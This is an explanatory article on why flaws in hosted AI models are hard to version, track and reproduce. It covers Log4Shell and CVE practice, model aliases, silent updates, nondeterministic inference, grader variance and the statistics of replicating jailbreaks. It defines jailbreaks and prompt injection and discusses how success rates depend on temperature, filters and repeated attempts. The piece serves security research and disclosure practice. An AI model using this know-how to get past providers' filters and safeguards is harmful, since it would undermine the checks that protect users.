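# Closed-source AI services and the difficulty of tracking, versioning and reproducing model vulnerabilities

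## What must a vulnerability report pin down, and why is that harder for a hosted AI model?

A vulnerability report describes a weakness in software so that other people can check it, repair it and find out whether it affects them. Software security has established conventions for these reports, most of which depend on software having numbered releases that anyone can keep a copy of. Many leading AI models instead run on their developers' own computers. Customers reach them over the internet, and the developer can change what is running without changing the name customers use. A researcher who gets such a model to misbehave may find a month later that nobody outside the company can check the result.

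The standard index of software vulnerabilities is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which the American non-profit MITRE manages. Each CVE record gives one publicly known vulnerability a unique number and lists the affected product versions. A flaw from 2021 shows how useful such a record can be when everyone is examining the same file.

### Log4Shell, from the first email to a checked server

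Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to log their activity. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. In 2013 they accepted a feature that let attackers run code on a machine if they could get text of their choosing into a log. The flaw, which came to light eight years later, is known as Log4Shell, and its number is CVE-2021-44228.

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the official US inquiry, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud emailed the Apache Software Foundation on 24 November 2021 with a description of the problem, a pointer to the vulnerable code, screenshots and a proof of concept (a small working demonstration). The pointer and the demonstration were useful because the engineer and the foundation's volunteers had the same source code. The volunteers were reviewing a fix by 29 November and added it to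 the code on 5 December. News of the flaw appeared on social media on 9 December, so Apache brought its plans forward and released version 2.15.0 with the CVE number the next day.

Apache Logging Services' *Security* page now gives the exact affected range as 2.0-beta9 to 2.3.1, 2.4 to 2.12.2, and 2.13.0 to 2.15.0, excluding the later version in each pair. The range has gaps because Apache issued separate fixed versions for older Java releases. The fault is in a single file, log4j-core, so programs that use only the companion file log4j-api are unaffected.

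The official record, MITRE's *Apache Log4j2 JNDI features do not protect against attacker controlled LDAP* (2021), is inconsistent about which versions are affected. Its prose description gives the affected range as running "through 2.15.0", while its structured version field lists 2.15.0 as unaffected. This is probably because the fix in 2.15.0 was incomplete in certain non-default configurations. Within days, the remaining flaw had its own identifier, CVE-2021-45046, and a new release, 2.16.0, to fix it. Anyone could check which account was right, because 2.15.0 was an unchanging file that they could download, attack and compare with neighbouring versions.

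People can still download versions of Log4j that are open to Log4Shell. The security firm Sonatype counted about 300 million Log4j downloads in 2025, and 40 million of them, or 13%, were vulnerable versions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* (2025). This is bad for security, but it means a student today can repeat the 2021 finding on the original software.

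Researchers have begun to automate this kind of repetition. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, built a system of AI agents that starts from a CVE record, gathers the relevant files, rebuilds the vulnerable environment and produces an exploit that a program can verify. It reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities published in 2024 and 2025, about 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 each. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*, reached 82.9% and 54.3% on two benchmarks that together contain 617 real vulnerabilities. These rates measure the agents' skill, not how many flaws a patient person could reproduce. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025), the best agents managed simple flaws in libraries but consistently failed on services that needed a login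 and several components running together. Rebuilding such a service requires knowing what all its parts were, whereas a library can be recovered from its version number alone.

In the last step, the user checks whether a particular machine has the flaw. CISA's *Mitigating Log4Shell and Other Log4j-Related Vulnerabilities*, an advisory that the US cybersecurity agency issued with partners in several countries, told organisations to list every system that used Log4j, with version numbers, and then to scan for vulnerable copies. It pointed them to aids that included a list of hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from the contents of a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a different hash, and with a sound method nobody can in practice construct two files that share one, so a matching hash shows that the copy on the server is identical to the file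 in the warning. The advisory also recommended scanning again after the repair, by more than one method. CERT/CC's *Apache Log4j allows insecure JNDI lookups*, a notice from a vulnerability coordination centre, offered a free tool for such scans.

Responding to the Log4j vulnerability was difficult because vulnerable copies were hard to find. Log4j has no list of customers, and one US federal department told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Once a technician had found a copy, however, its version and hash were enough to identify it.

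CISA's *Apache Log4j Vulnerability Guidance* (2021) referred users to the vendor for updates when Log4j was part of a product or service that another company maintained. If the vendor ran the software on its own machines, its customers had no file to hash and no version to look up. Users of most leading AI models are always in this position.

### Software that the user never holds

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that a company runs on its own computers and customers use over the internet, such as web-based email. An application programming interface (API) defines the requests one program can send to another and the form of the replies. When a company offers an AI model through an API, a customer's program can send text to the model over the internet and receive its answer. A hosted model is an AI model that runs on the provider's computers and that people use through a website or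 an API, without downloading it.

The customer does not get the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that are adjusted in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Some developers publish their models' weights as files. A researcher who finds a flaw in such a model can record the files' hash, keep a copy and run the same attack years later. The instructions given to the model, the settings and the software that ran it also shape its answers, so the researcher has to record those too, but all of them are under the researcher's control.

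A researcher identifies a hosted model by its name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the name only routes a request to a service, and that the provider assembles the served configuration (the weights and everything else that shapes the answer) when the request arrives. The provider can change any part of this configuration without changing the name. Publishing the weights does not always remove the problem, because many people use these models through third-party hosts. They cannot tell from the name whether the host is running the published files or a compressed or altered version.

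### Flaws in the model and flaws in the product

Reports about hosted models cover four kinds of problem. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its provider has trained or set it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. A model can also leak its training data by repeating passages from it. The New York Times offered evidence of this when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had trained ChatGPT on its articles without permission. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites the lawsuit to show how complicated it is to replicate and verify such claims. The fourth kind is an ordinary web flaw, such as an error in the login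 code that lets one customer read another's conversations.

A useful report has to make clear whether the researcher attacked the model through the API or a finished application built on top of it, since a result for one may not hold for the other. An error in the login code is a flaw in the product around the model, and engineers would have to correct the faulty lines whatever model the product used. A jailbreak exploits the model's own behaviour, so there are no faulty lines to correct. The provider may retrain the model, or it may put a filter in front of it, which leaves the weakness in the weights although the product no longer shows it. Prompt injection involves both the model and the product. The model follows the hidden instructions, but the damage depends on what the product allows the model to do, so an assistant that can send email is more dangerous than one that can only summarise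 it.

Model flaws are also a matter of degree. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everybody expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, while a report of an easy and repeatable way past the filter is valuable. A report of a jailbreak that worked once is similarly of little use. Readers need the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attack achieves its aim, and the number of attempts behind it. A single failed attempt to repeat the attack does little to refute the report, even if the model hasn't changed.

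### Unknown version, no second run, no agreed entry

Cattell and colleagues observe that closed APIs make vulnerabilities hard to track and index, that users cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem after the provider has fixed it. These problems have different causes, although people often treat them as one, and solving one may not solve the others.

Ristea and Mavroudis describe the problem of an unknown version with a formula, r(i; c) = s. Here i is an identifier such as a model name, c is the context of the request (its time, user, region and so on), r is the mechanism that maps the identifier to a system, and s is the configuration that answers. The identifier is stable over a set of contexts C if every c in C leads to the same s. They call a security claim bound if its identifier leads to an actual configuration and is stable over the contexts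 in which people will use the claim, and unbound otherwise. "Log4j-core 2.14.1 has this flaw" is a bound claim for practical purposes, because the package registry gives everyone the same file. A claim about a hosted model may be unbound and still true of the system the researcher tested, but nobody can use the name to find that system again.

This makes a failed replication harder to interpret. With Log4j, a second researcher who cannot reproduce a flaw concludes that the first was mistaken or that the two used different methods. With a hosted model, the provider may also have changed the system in the meantime, and an outsider often cannot tell which of the three explanations is right. Regulators face the same uncertainty. Authorities in several jurisdictions took action after reports in late December 2025 that xAI's chatbot Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, but Ristea and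 Mavroudis note that it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which version xAI had replaced it with.

Programmers had to build stable references for ordinary software. In 2016, the removal of one small package, left-pad, from a public registry broke thousands of programs that depended on it, and programmers have since relied more on hashes and on files that lock a project to exact versions. The unknown version of a hosted model is likewise an engineering problem, and a provider could greatly reduce it by issuing identifiers that change whenever the system does.

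Even if a provider labelled every configuration perfectly, a researcher who knew exactly which one had a flaw could not run it once the provider had withdrawn it. The provider may well have kept a copy, but outsiders could not check the finding, and they are the people who need an independent check. Often the old configuration becomes unavailable because the provider has repaired the flaw. Outsiders can attack the new configuration to see whether it resists, but they cannot try a new variant of the attack on the old one, so they have trouble telling whether the provider fixed the underlying weakness or blocked one particular input. By contrast, the researchers who examined Log4j 2.15.0 could compare the old and new releases directly.

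The lack of an agreed entry has less to do with hosting. The CVE list is accompanied by standard names for products, a standard catalogue of weakness types and a standard severity score, on which Log4Shell got the maximum of 10.0. The list's definition of a vulnerability requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. An error that exposes customers' conversations easily fits that definition, but a jailbreak that produces a forbidden recipe fits awkwardly if at all. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose the wider term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. In 2024 they found no agreed scheme for classifying the harms that models cause. That may be because the field is young, since the catalogue of software weaknesses also arrived years after the CVE list began in 1999.

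Either of these difficulties can occur without the other. A researcher who jailbreaks a downloadable model can give its hash, and anybody can repeat the attack, but it may still be unclear where to file the result. With a hosted model, the reverse can happen. Even if a register gave every reported jailbreak a number, two people who had attacked the same model name a month apart would not know whether they had reported the same flaw.

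## What can change behind an unchanged model name?

The served configuration of a hosted model has about ten layers, from the name in a request to the chips that compute the answer. Some changes to these layers appear in public documentation. A silent update is a change that the provider neither announces nor shows in the model name.

### One request, from name to answer

A customer's program can send a question to OpenAI using the model name gpt-4o. This name is an alias, which OpenAI may point to a newer model at any time. In July 2026, it pointed to gpt-4o-2024-08-06, according to OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-4o*. The dated name is a snapshot, which OpenAI presents as fixed.

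A provider can point an alias to a new model, and a program that uses the alias then gets that model without any change to its own code. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, on 13 January 2026 the company pointed gpt-realtime-mini and several other audio and video names to snapshots from December 2025, and it listed the older dated names for customers who wanted to keep using the earlier versions. The alias chat-latest points to a recent ChatGPT model and is designed to change. OpenAI released or updated it five times between May and October 2026.

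Next, a router sends the request to one of several groups of machines. The choice can depend on how busy they are, where the customer wants the data processed and how much the customer pays for speed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and sells an "Ultrafast" mode for it, which customers select with a separate setting without changing the model name. Two reports about "gpt-6-astra" may therefore describe different tiers of service, and readers can't tell unless both reports include the setting.

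The service then puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the customer's text. API customers usually write much of the system prompt themselves. In a finished product such as ChatGPT, the provider writes it, and users normally cannot see it.

If the model has tools, the material they return, such as web search results or stored documents, also goes into the prompt. This material can change from one day to the next while the model stays the same. The tools change too. In June 2026, OpenAI extended its web search to return images as well as text. These changes matter for prompt injection because attackers hide their instructions in the material that tools return.

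An image encoder converts pictures into numbers that the model can process. On 13 March 2026, OpenAI fixed a small bug in GPT-5.4's encoder and told customers they did not need to do anything. On 25 September, it fixed another image-encoding bug, in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had released three days earlier. It advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. The model names stayed the same both times. Anyone who measured an image-based attack on GPT-6 Sol in its first three days therefore measured a system that customers can no longer use.

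Filters may check the request before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the customer. Many are classifiers, smaller AI models that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. OpenAI also monitors some of GPT-6 Astra's work as an agent while it is in progress, and a check can stop a conversation for review.

A provider can replace the weights, which are what most people mean by "the model", with a retrained set, or store the existing ones less precisely. Rounding each weight to fewer digits (quantisation) saves memory and money but loses some accuracy. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention that providers might quietly switch to quantised versions, or to lighter models at busy times.

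At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the sampling settings determine how the service picks one. The best-known setting is temperature. At zero, the service should always pick the most probable token, and at higher values it picks less probable tokens more often. If a request doesn't specify a temperature, the service uses the provider's default, which the provider may change. OpenAI does not accept a custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra, so researchers cannot keep this setting constant themselves.

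The last two layers are the serving software, which organises the calculations, and the chips that perform them. On 3 February 2026 OpenAI announced that improvements to its serving software had made GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex about 40% faster, with the weights unchanged. Such a change can alter how the machines round and add numbers, and a tiny numerical difference occasionally changes which token the model picks. These differences are one reason hosted models give different answers to identical requests.

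### What providers promise about a fixed name

A customer who uses a snapshot avoids the moving alias. How many of the other layers stay still depends on the provider.

On its model pages, OpenAI offers snapshots as a way to lock in a version so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". OpenAI is promising consistent results there, without specifying which components it may replace. The *GPT-6 Astra* page has the same sentence, but the only name listed under snapshots and aliases is the undated gpt-6-astra, which OpenAI labels the default snapshot. A customer cannot tell from the page whether that name would still refer to the current model if OpenAI released a revised one.

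Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* contains the most specific promise. Each model ID keeps the same weights for as long as it exists, and an updated model gets a new ID. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change, and Anthropic acknowledges that such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. It says that if a previously stable ID starts to behave unexpectedly, such an update is the most likely cause. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* had said more simply that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform and "do not change".

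The newer wording is a weaker guarantee, but it is more useful to a researcher because it specifies which layers may change. "Minor", however, is a judgement about ordinary use. Safety classifiers affect whether a jailbreak succeeds, so an update that most customers never notice could stop an attack that used to work nearly every time.

An Anthropic model name without a date may be either an alias or a fixed snapshot. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model IDs with the 4.6 generation. Anthropic said in 2025 that it typically moved the older aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release.

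Google makes the weakest promise of the three. Its guide to the Gemini API says only that stable models, such as gemini-3.6-flash, "usually don't change". An alias such as gemini-flash-latest switches to each new release of that type of model. In July 2026 Google promised two weeks' notice by email before any such switch. By October it promised notice only for breaking changes, meaning changes likely to stop existing programs from working. A switch to a model that is much easier to jailbreak may not stop any program from working, so it might come without notice.

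Many programs do not request a fixed model version even when one is available. In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) ran an automated checker over 200 open-source systems that use language models. It found requests without a fixed version in 72 (36%). The researchers inspected 23 of these alerts by hand and judged 22 correct, but they did not estimate how many cases the checker had missed, so the true share may be higher. The checker also found 73 systems that left the temperature at the provider's default. If someone reports a flaw in an application that does not fix the model version, its developers may be unable to tell which model was answering unless they kept a record.

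### Rollouts, regions and retirement

The same name can refer to different configurations at the same time. In a staged rollout, the provider gives a new version to a small share of users, watches for problems and then extends it to the rest. In an A/B test, it gives two groups different versions to compare them. A researcher in one group may report a flaw that nobody outside that group can find. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give 9 July 2026 as the start of GPT-5.6 Sol's rollout in ChatGPT. During such a rollout, two people who both say they used ChatGPT may have used different models.

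The service behind a model name can also vary by location. Since August 2026 OpenAI has let API customers choose a processing region for individual requests, and GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast mode is not available for requests processed in the EU. Customers using Anthropic's models on the Amazon and Google clouds can choose between global routing, which sends a request wherever there is capacity, and regional routing, which keeps it in one area. A model does not necessarily behave differently in a different data centre, but Ristea and Mavroudis point out that providers may also run separate deployments for separate jurisdictions and apply extra policies to particular accounts, and an outsider with one account in one country would not see either.

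Providers eventually retire even stable snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. The first GPT-5 snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release. If a researcher spent the first year after its release developing an attack on it and then published, others would have four months to check the result. Some variants are retired much sooner. OpenAI released gpt-5.3-chat-latest on 3 March 2026, pointed it to a newer model on 16 March and scheduled its shutdown for 10 August.

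Retirement dates can change. In its *Vertex AI release notes* for April 2026, Google Cloud reset the retirement date of three Gemini 2.5 models to 16 October. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated capacity through its sales team, but this is of little help to a researcher who only wants to repeat one experiment.

A request for a retired model name on Google Cloud typically returns a 404 error, so the researcher at least knows that the old model is gone. After an alias moves to a different model, the service returns an ordinary answer from that model instead of an error.

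### Resolution, stability and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis's terms help distinguish these situations. Resolution, the r in their formula r(i; c) = s, is the step from a name to a configuration. In July 2026, the name gpt-4o resolved to the August 2024 snapshot together with whatever filters, software and hardware OpenAI had put around it. If a name leads to no configuration, as when a retired name produces an error, they write the result as ⊥.

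Ristea and Mavroudis use the term "referential stability" for how consistently a name refers to the same thing across contexts, and they illustrate its degrees with Git, a system for tracking versions of code. A Git branch is a name that moves forward as people add work to it. A tag marks a fixed point, such as a release, and stays there by convention, although its owner can move it. A commit hash is computed from the content itself, so it cannot refer to anything else. A model snapshot is most like a tag, since it is stable as long as the provider keeps its promise not to change it. The context matters as much as the name, because a snapshot could be stable for one customer over an afternoon but unstable over a month or between two countries.

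Whether a security claim is bound also depends on the context. Suppose a team reports that an attack on a snapshot succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts. If the provider leaves the configuration unchanged for a year, the claim is bound for that year, and a second team that gets 5 successes has good reason to question the first team's methods. But if the provider tightens an input filter in the second month, the claim becomes unbound, and the second team's result is no longer a fair test of it.

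Ristea and Mavroudis call a name unstable when it leads to configurations that are "materially different", and they count only components that may affect the behaviour in question. A new type of chip might matter for a claim about a model's exact wording but not for one about jailbreaks. Someone therefore has to judge or measure whether a given change matters before applying the definition to a real service.

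### A test of OpenAI's version label

Ristea and Mavroudis judge that OpenAI has provided the most detailed version label of any company. Its older Chat Completions API can return a code named system_fingerprint with each answer. OpenAI says this code identifies the backend configuration that handled the request, and has advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that something has changed. If a snapshot always used one configuration, a researcher who sent the same request every day might expect the same code each time.

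Ristea and Mavroudis tested this between 11 March and 10 May 2026 with two aliases and four snapshots. In each measurement they sent one request 100 times to one model name. They kept the prompt, the temperature (zero), the seed (a number that lets a service repeat its random choices) and the other settings the same throughout. Every request came from the same US account and internet address. OpenAI's code can depend on the customer's settings as well as on OpenAI's own systems, so they held the settings constant to ensure that any variation came from OpenAI's side. They collected 69,600 codes, 11,600 for each name.

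| Model name | Kind of name | Distinct codes | Share of the commonest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

Every model name returned at least 37 different codes in two months, and each code appeared in less than a fifth of any name's answers. A researcher who recorded the code from a successful attack would have been unlikely to get the same code on the next request.

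The pattern of shared codes suggests that a code depends on the model and also on something that varies far more often. The alias gpt-4o and its snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, shared 121 codes, or 88.3% of the alias's codes and 94.0% of the snapshot's. The alias gpt-4.1 and its snapshot shared 156, or 70.0% and 95.7% respectively. The May and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o shared no codes with each other or with any other name. These results fit OpenAI's account of which snapshots its aliases point to.

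OpenAI has not published what a change in the code reflects, so a changed code does not prove changed behaviour. Two codes might stand for two groups of machines that run identical weights with identical filters. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded the codes but did not test whether answers with different codes differed in quality or safety. They describe the variation as noise that outside tests must tolerate without treating it as a change of model. The year before, in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found some evidence of steady behaviour when they monitored 19 OpenAI model endpoints, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, with a statistical test of their outputs and detected no changes.

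An unchanged code would also offer little reassurance, since nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a new safety filter would alter it. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names was stable enough to support security claims. Their data are convincing evidence that customers cannot use the code as a version number, but not enough to establish how often OpenAI changed anything that would affect an attack. The study also covered only one provider, older models and a single US account, so it could not detect differences between regions or customers.

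Ristea and Mavroudis found that OpenAI had marked the label as deprecated and left it out of the newer Responses API. OpenAI requires that API for anyone who gives GPT-6 Astra tools to use, so researchers who test whether the model follows instructions hidden in a tool's results don't receive the label.

### Grok in 2025

Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok kept its name but ran with a modified system prompt for users on the social network X. At the time, xAI attributed two of them to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. Anyone with the right access can rewrite a system prompt without training the model, so the weights may well have stayed the same throughout. A researcher using the API with different instructions might have noticed nothing. In these cases the public at least learned that the system prompt had changed, although it had to rely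 on the company's account.

Outsiders learned less after the reports of sexualised images that December. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and a bipartisan coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Outsiders still could not tell what xAI had changed, they write.

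To choose the right test, an investigator would need to know what xAI had changed. If xAI had retrained the model, the investigator would test whether the new weights could still produce such images. If it had added a filter, the weights might still be able to produce them, and the investigator would look for requests that got past the filter. If it had changed the system prompt, the investigator would try to get the model to disregard its instructions.

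According to Ristea and Mavroudis, a regulator in this position can either repeat its tests on a fixed schedule or treat every conversation as possibly involving an untested system. Both options are expensive, and neither would bring back the version people were using in December.

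## Why can an attack work once and fail the next time on the same model?

A hosted model can refuse a request and comply with the identical request a minute later, even if the provider has changed nothing. Most services choose each token partly at random, and the computed token probabilities also vary slightly between runs. Anyone repeating a reported attack has to allow for this variation before attributing a different result to an update.

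### How a service picks the next token

For every possible next token, the model computes a score called a logit. Chauvin and colleagues give the standard formula for turning logits into probabilities at a temperature T:

P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over every token in the model's vocabulary. A low temperature widens the gaps between the logits, and a high one narrows them. Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance, one that begins a refusal (logit 3) and one that begins a compliant answer (logit 1). The compliant token has a probability of 12% at a temperature of 1, 2% at 0.5 and 27% at 2. The formula doesn't work at a temperature of zero, where the service always picks the token with the highest logit, here the refusal. The first few tokens strongly affect the rest of the response, because the model continues from what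 it has already written.

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), one attack's success rate rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. But when Monteuuis, Chen and Petit ran four attacks against five downloadable models in *The Great Pretender* (2026), the same change in temperature moved success rates in no consistent direction, and by at most 18 percentage points.

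Researchers cannot choose the temperature for some models, such as GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise tells customers to leave out temperature and two related sampling settings. With these models, researchers have to accept the provider's setting and repeat the attack often enough to measure its success rate.

### Different answers at temperature zero

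Even at temperature zero, where there are no random choices left, identical requests often get different answers because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

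He repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models, and got exactly the same result every time. He argues that the common explanation for the changing order, that a GPU's many cores work at once and finish in an unpredictable order, does not apply when a language model produces an answer.

The order of the additions depends on how many requests other customers are sending. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. Each core can add up whole rows of numbers by itself in a large batch, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may divide each row among several cores and then add their partial totals. The same row can therefore give slightly different results in a large batch and a small one.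 Customers cannot see or control how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them.

These small errors pass from layer to layer and can eventually change the generated text, as *LLM-42* (2026) describes. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and *DiFR* (2025) points out that the choice of sub-network can depend on which other requests the server is processing.

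To measure the effect, He sent the same harmless request, for information about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times to a large downloadable Qwen model at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". He then replaced the software's summing routines with batch-invariant ones, which add each row in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

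A rounding error changes the output only where two tokens are almost equally likely. If one of them begins a refusal and the other an answer, another customer's traffic could determine whether a jailbreak works. The experiment by He used one harmless request, so it does not show how often that happens. Outsiders have seen the same kind of variation in a commercial service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of answers from OpenAI's API, generated with fixed seeds, differed at a small number of token positions. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and found that the log probabilities it returned for possible next tokens kept fluctuating around their averages.

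### The cost of identical answers

A service that uses a temperature above zero needs both a seed and batch-invariant software to return the same answer every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed makes the random choices repeatable and the software makes the arithmetic repeatable.

Making the arithmetic repeatable slows the server. In He's test, a server with one GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with its normal software, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Developers of SGLang, a free program for serving models, later reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). They recommended this mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM, another free serving program, offers a similar mode. In November 2026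 it was still a beta feature that users had to switch on, according to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*.

The large commercial services do not generally promise repeatable answers. In *Create chat completion*, OpenAI offers only a "best effort" to repeat an answer when a customer supplies a seed, and it has marked that setting as deprecated. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, warns that answers can vary even when the seed and OpenAI's configuration code are both the same. Cohere, a smaller AI company, says that consecutive requests with the same seed will get the same tokens. But it warns that model updates may invalidate the seed, so a researcher who can repeat an attack the same afternoon may not be able to a year later.

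A provider that adopted He's fix would still have to keep the hardware and the rest of the software constant, because the routines give identical results only on the same setup. The fix therefore does not remove the need to record the served configuration.

### The grader also varies

Researchers who run an attack hundreds of times rarely read all the answers. They usually have another AI model label each one as harmful or harmless, and this grader can also label the same answer differently from one run to the next.

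Monteuuis and colleagues first counted an attack as successful if the grader called the answer harmful once, and then only if it did so ten times out of ten. Under the stricter rule, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and grader. The drop disappeared when they set the grader's temperature to zero, so it came from the grader and not from the model under attack. Some comparisons used only ten prompts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but a grader that gives different verdicts on the same answer can clearly make a consistent attack look unreliable.

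The choice of grader can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers asked for forbidden material several times without changing the request. The success rate was 100% when they counted every answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success, but 50% when a language model judged the content of the answers. An informal reading by the researchers suggested 42%. Two teams could therefore report very different rates from the same answers.

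### How many failures are enough?

Suppose an attack works 20% of the time, and a provider's staff member tries it ten times to check a report. All ten attempts fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so roughly one in nine such checks would wrongly suggest that the attack doesn't work. It takes 14 failures in a row to bring this probability below 5%, a common threshold in statistics, and far more for attacks that succeed much less often.

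| True success rate | Chance that ten attempts all fail | Failures in a row needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 2% | 82% | 149 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

An attack that succeeds 2% of the time can still do harm because an attacker can repeat it. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 87%, unless the provider notices and blocks the account.

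The rule of three estimates how high an attack's success rate could be after a run of failures. If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. This approximation comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the success rate p when n is large, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is 3% after 100 failures and 1% after 300. After ten failures, the rule gives 30% and the exact calculation gives 26%, so the attack could still work a quarter of the time.

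The calculations in the table use a known true rate, but the person who reported the attack has only an estimate. Four successes in 20 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 44% by the standard exact method. If the true rate is 6%, a tester would need 49 failures in a row, rather than 14, to get below the 5% threshold.

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but a published success rate may not describe such attempts. Many papers, including *The Great Pretender*, measure the share of forbidden requests on which an attack works. A rate of 20% could then mean that the attack always works on a fifth of the requests and never on the others. Someone who repeated the attack a thousand times on a request where it never works would learn nothing about the other requests.

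Some providers now set a minimum success rate for reported attacks. OpenAI (2026), in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, requires that a reported prompt injection work at least 50% of the time, but does not specify how many attempts it will make. If it made ten attempts and required five successes, it would have about a 17% chance of wrongly rejecting an attack with a true success rate of 60%.

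### Comparing two dates

To find out whether an attack has become less effective, a researcher has to compare two estimates, each with its own uncertainty. Suppose an attack succeeded in 20 of 100 attempts in March and 12 of 100 in June, with the same input, settings and grader. The difference is 8 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is

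√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.052

or 5.2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (1.96, to be exact) on either side, from −2 to 18 points. It includes zero, so the results are compatible with no change at all. They are also compatible with a drop of 18 points, so the researcher should not conclude that the model stayed the same.

With 400 attempts on each date and the same two rates, the standard error halves and the interval runs from 3 to 13 points, so chance is now a poor explanation for the difference. The researcher still doesn't know which layer of the served configuration changed, or whether the provider meant to stop this attack.

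If the provider has replaced the configuration by June, nobody can add 300 more attempts to the March sample, so the sample's size limits the precision of every later comparison. Running a few hundred attempts at the time of discovery is therefore worthwhile, even when the first few have convinced everyone that the flaw is real. The attempts should be close together in time, because an update partway through would combine results from two systems in one estimate.

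### What a failed replication can mean

A replication can fail because of a mistaken report, a different method, a changed model or chance. Of these, more attempts can rule out only chance. Suppose the first researcher reported 4 successes in 20 attempts and the second gets none in 149. Even if the true success rate were 6%, at the bottom of the first researcher's range, 149 straight failures would happen about once in 10,000 times. Any of the other three causes would produce such a run, so another thousand failures would not help to choose between them.

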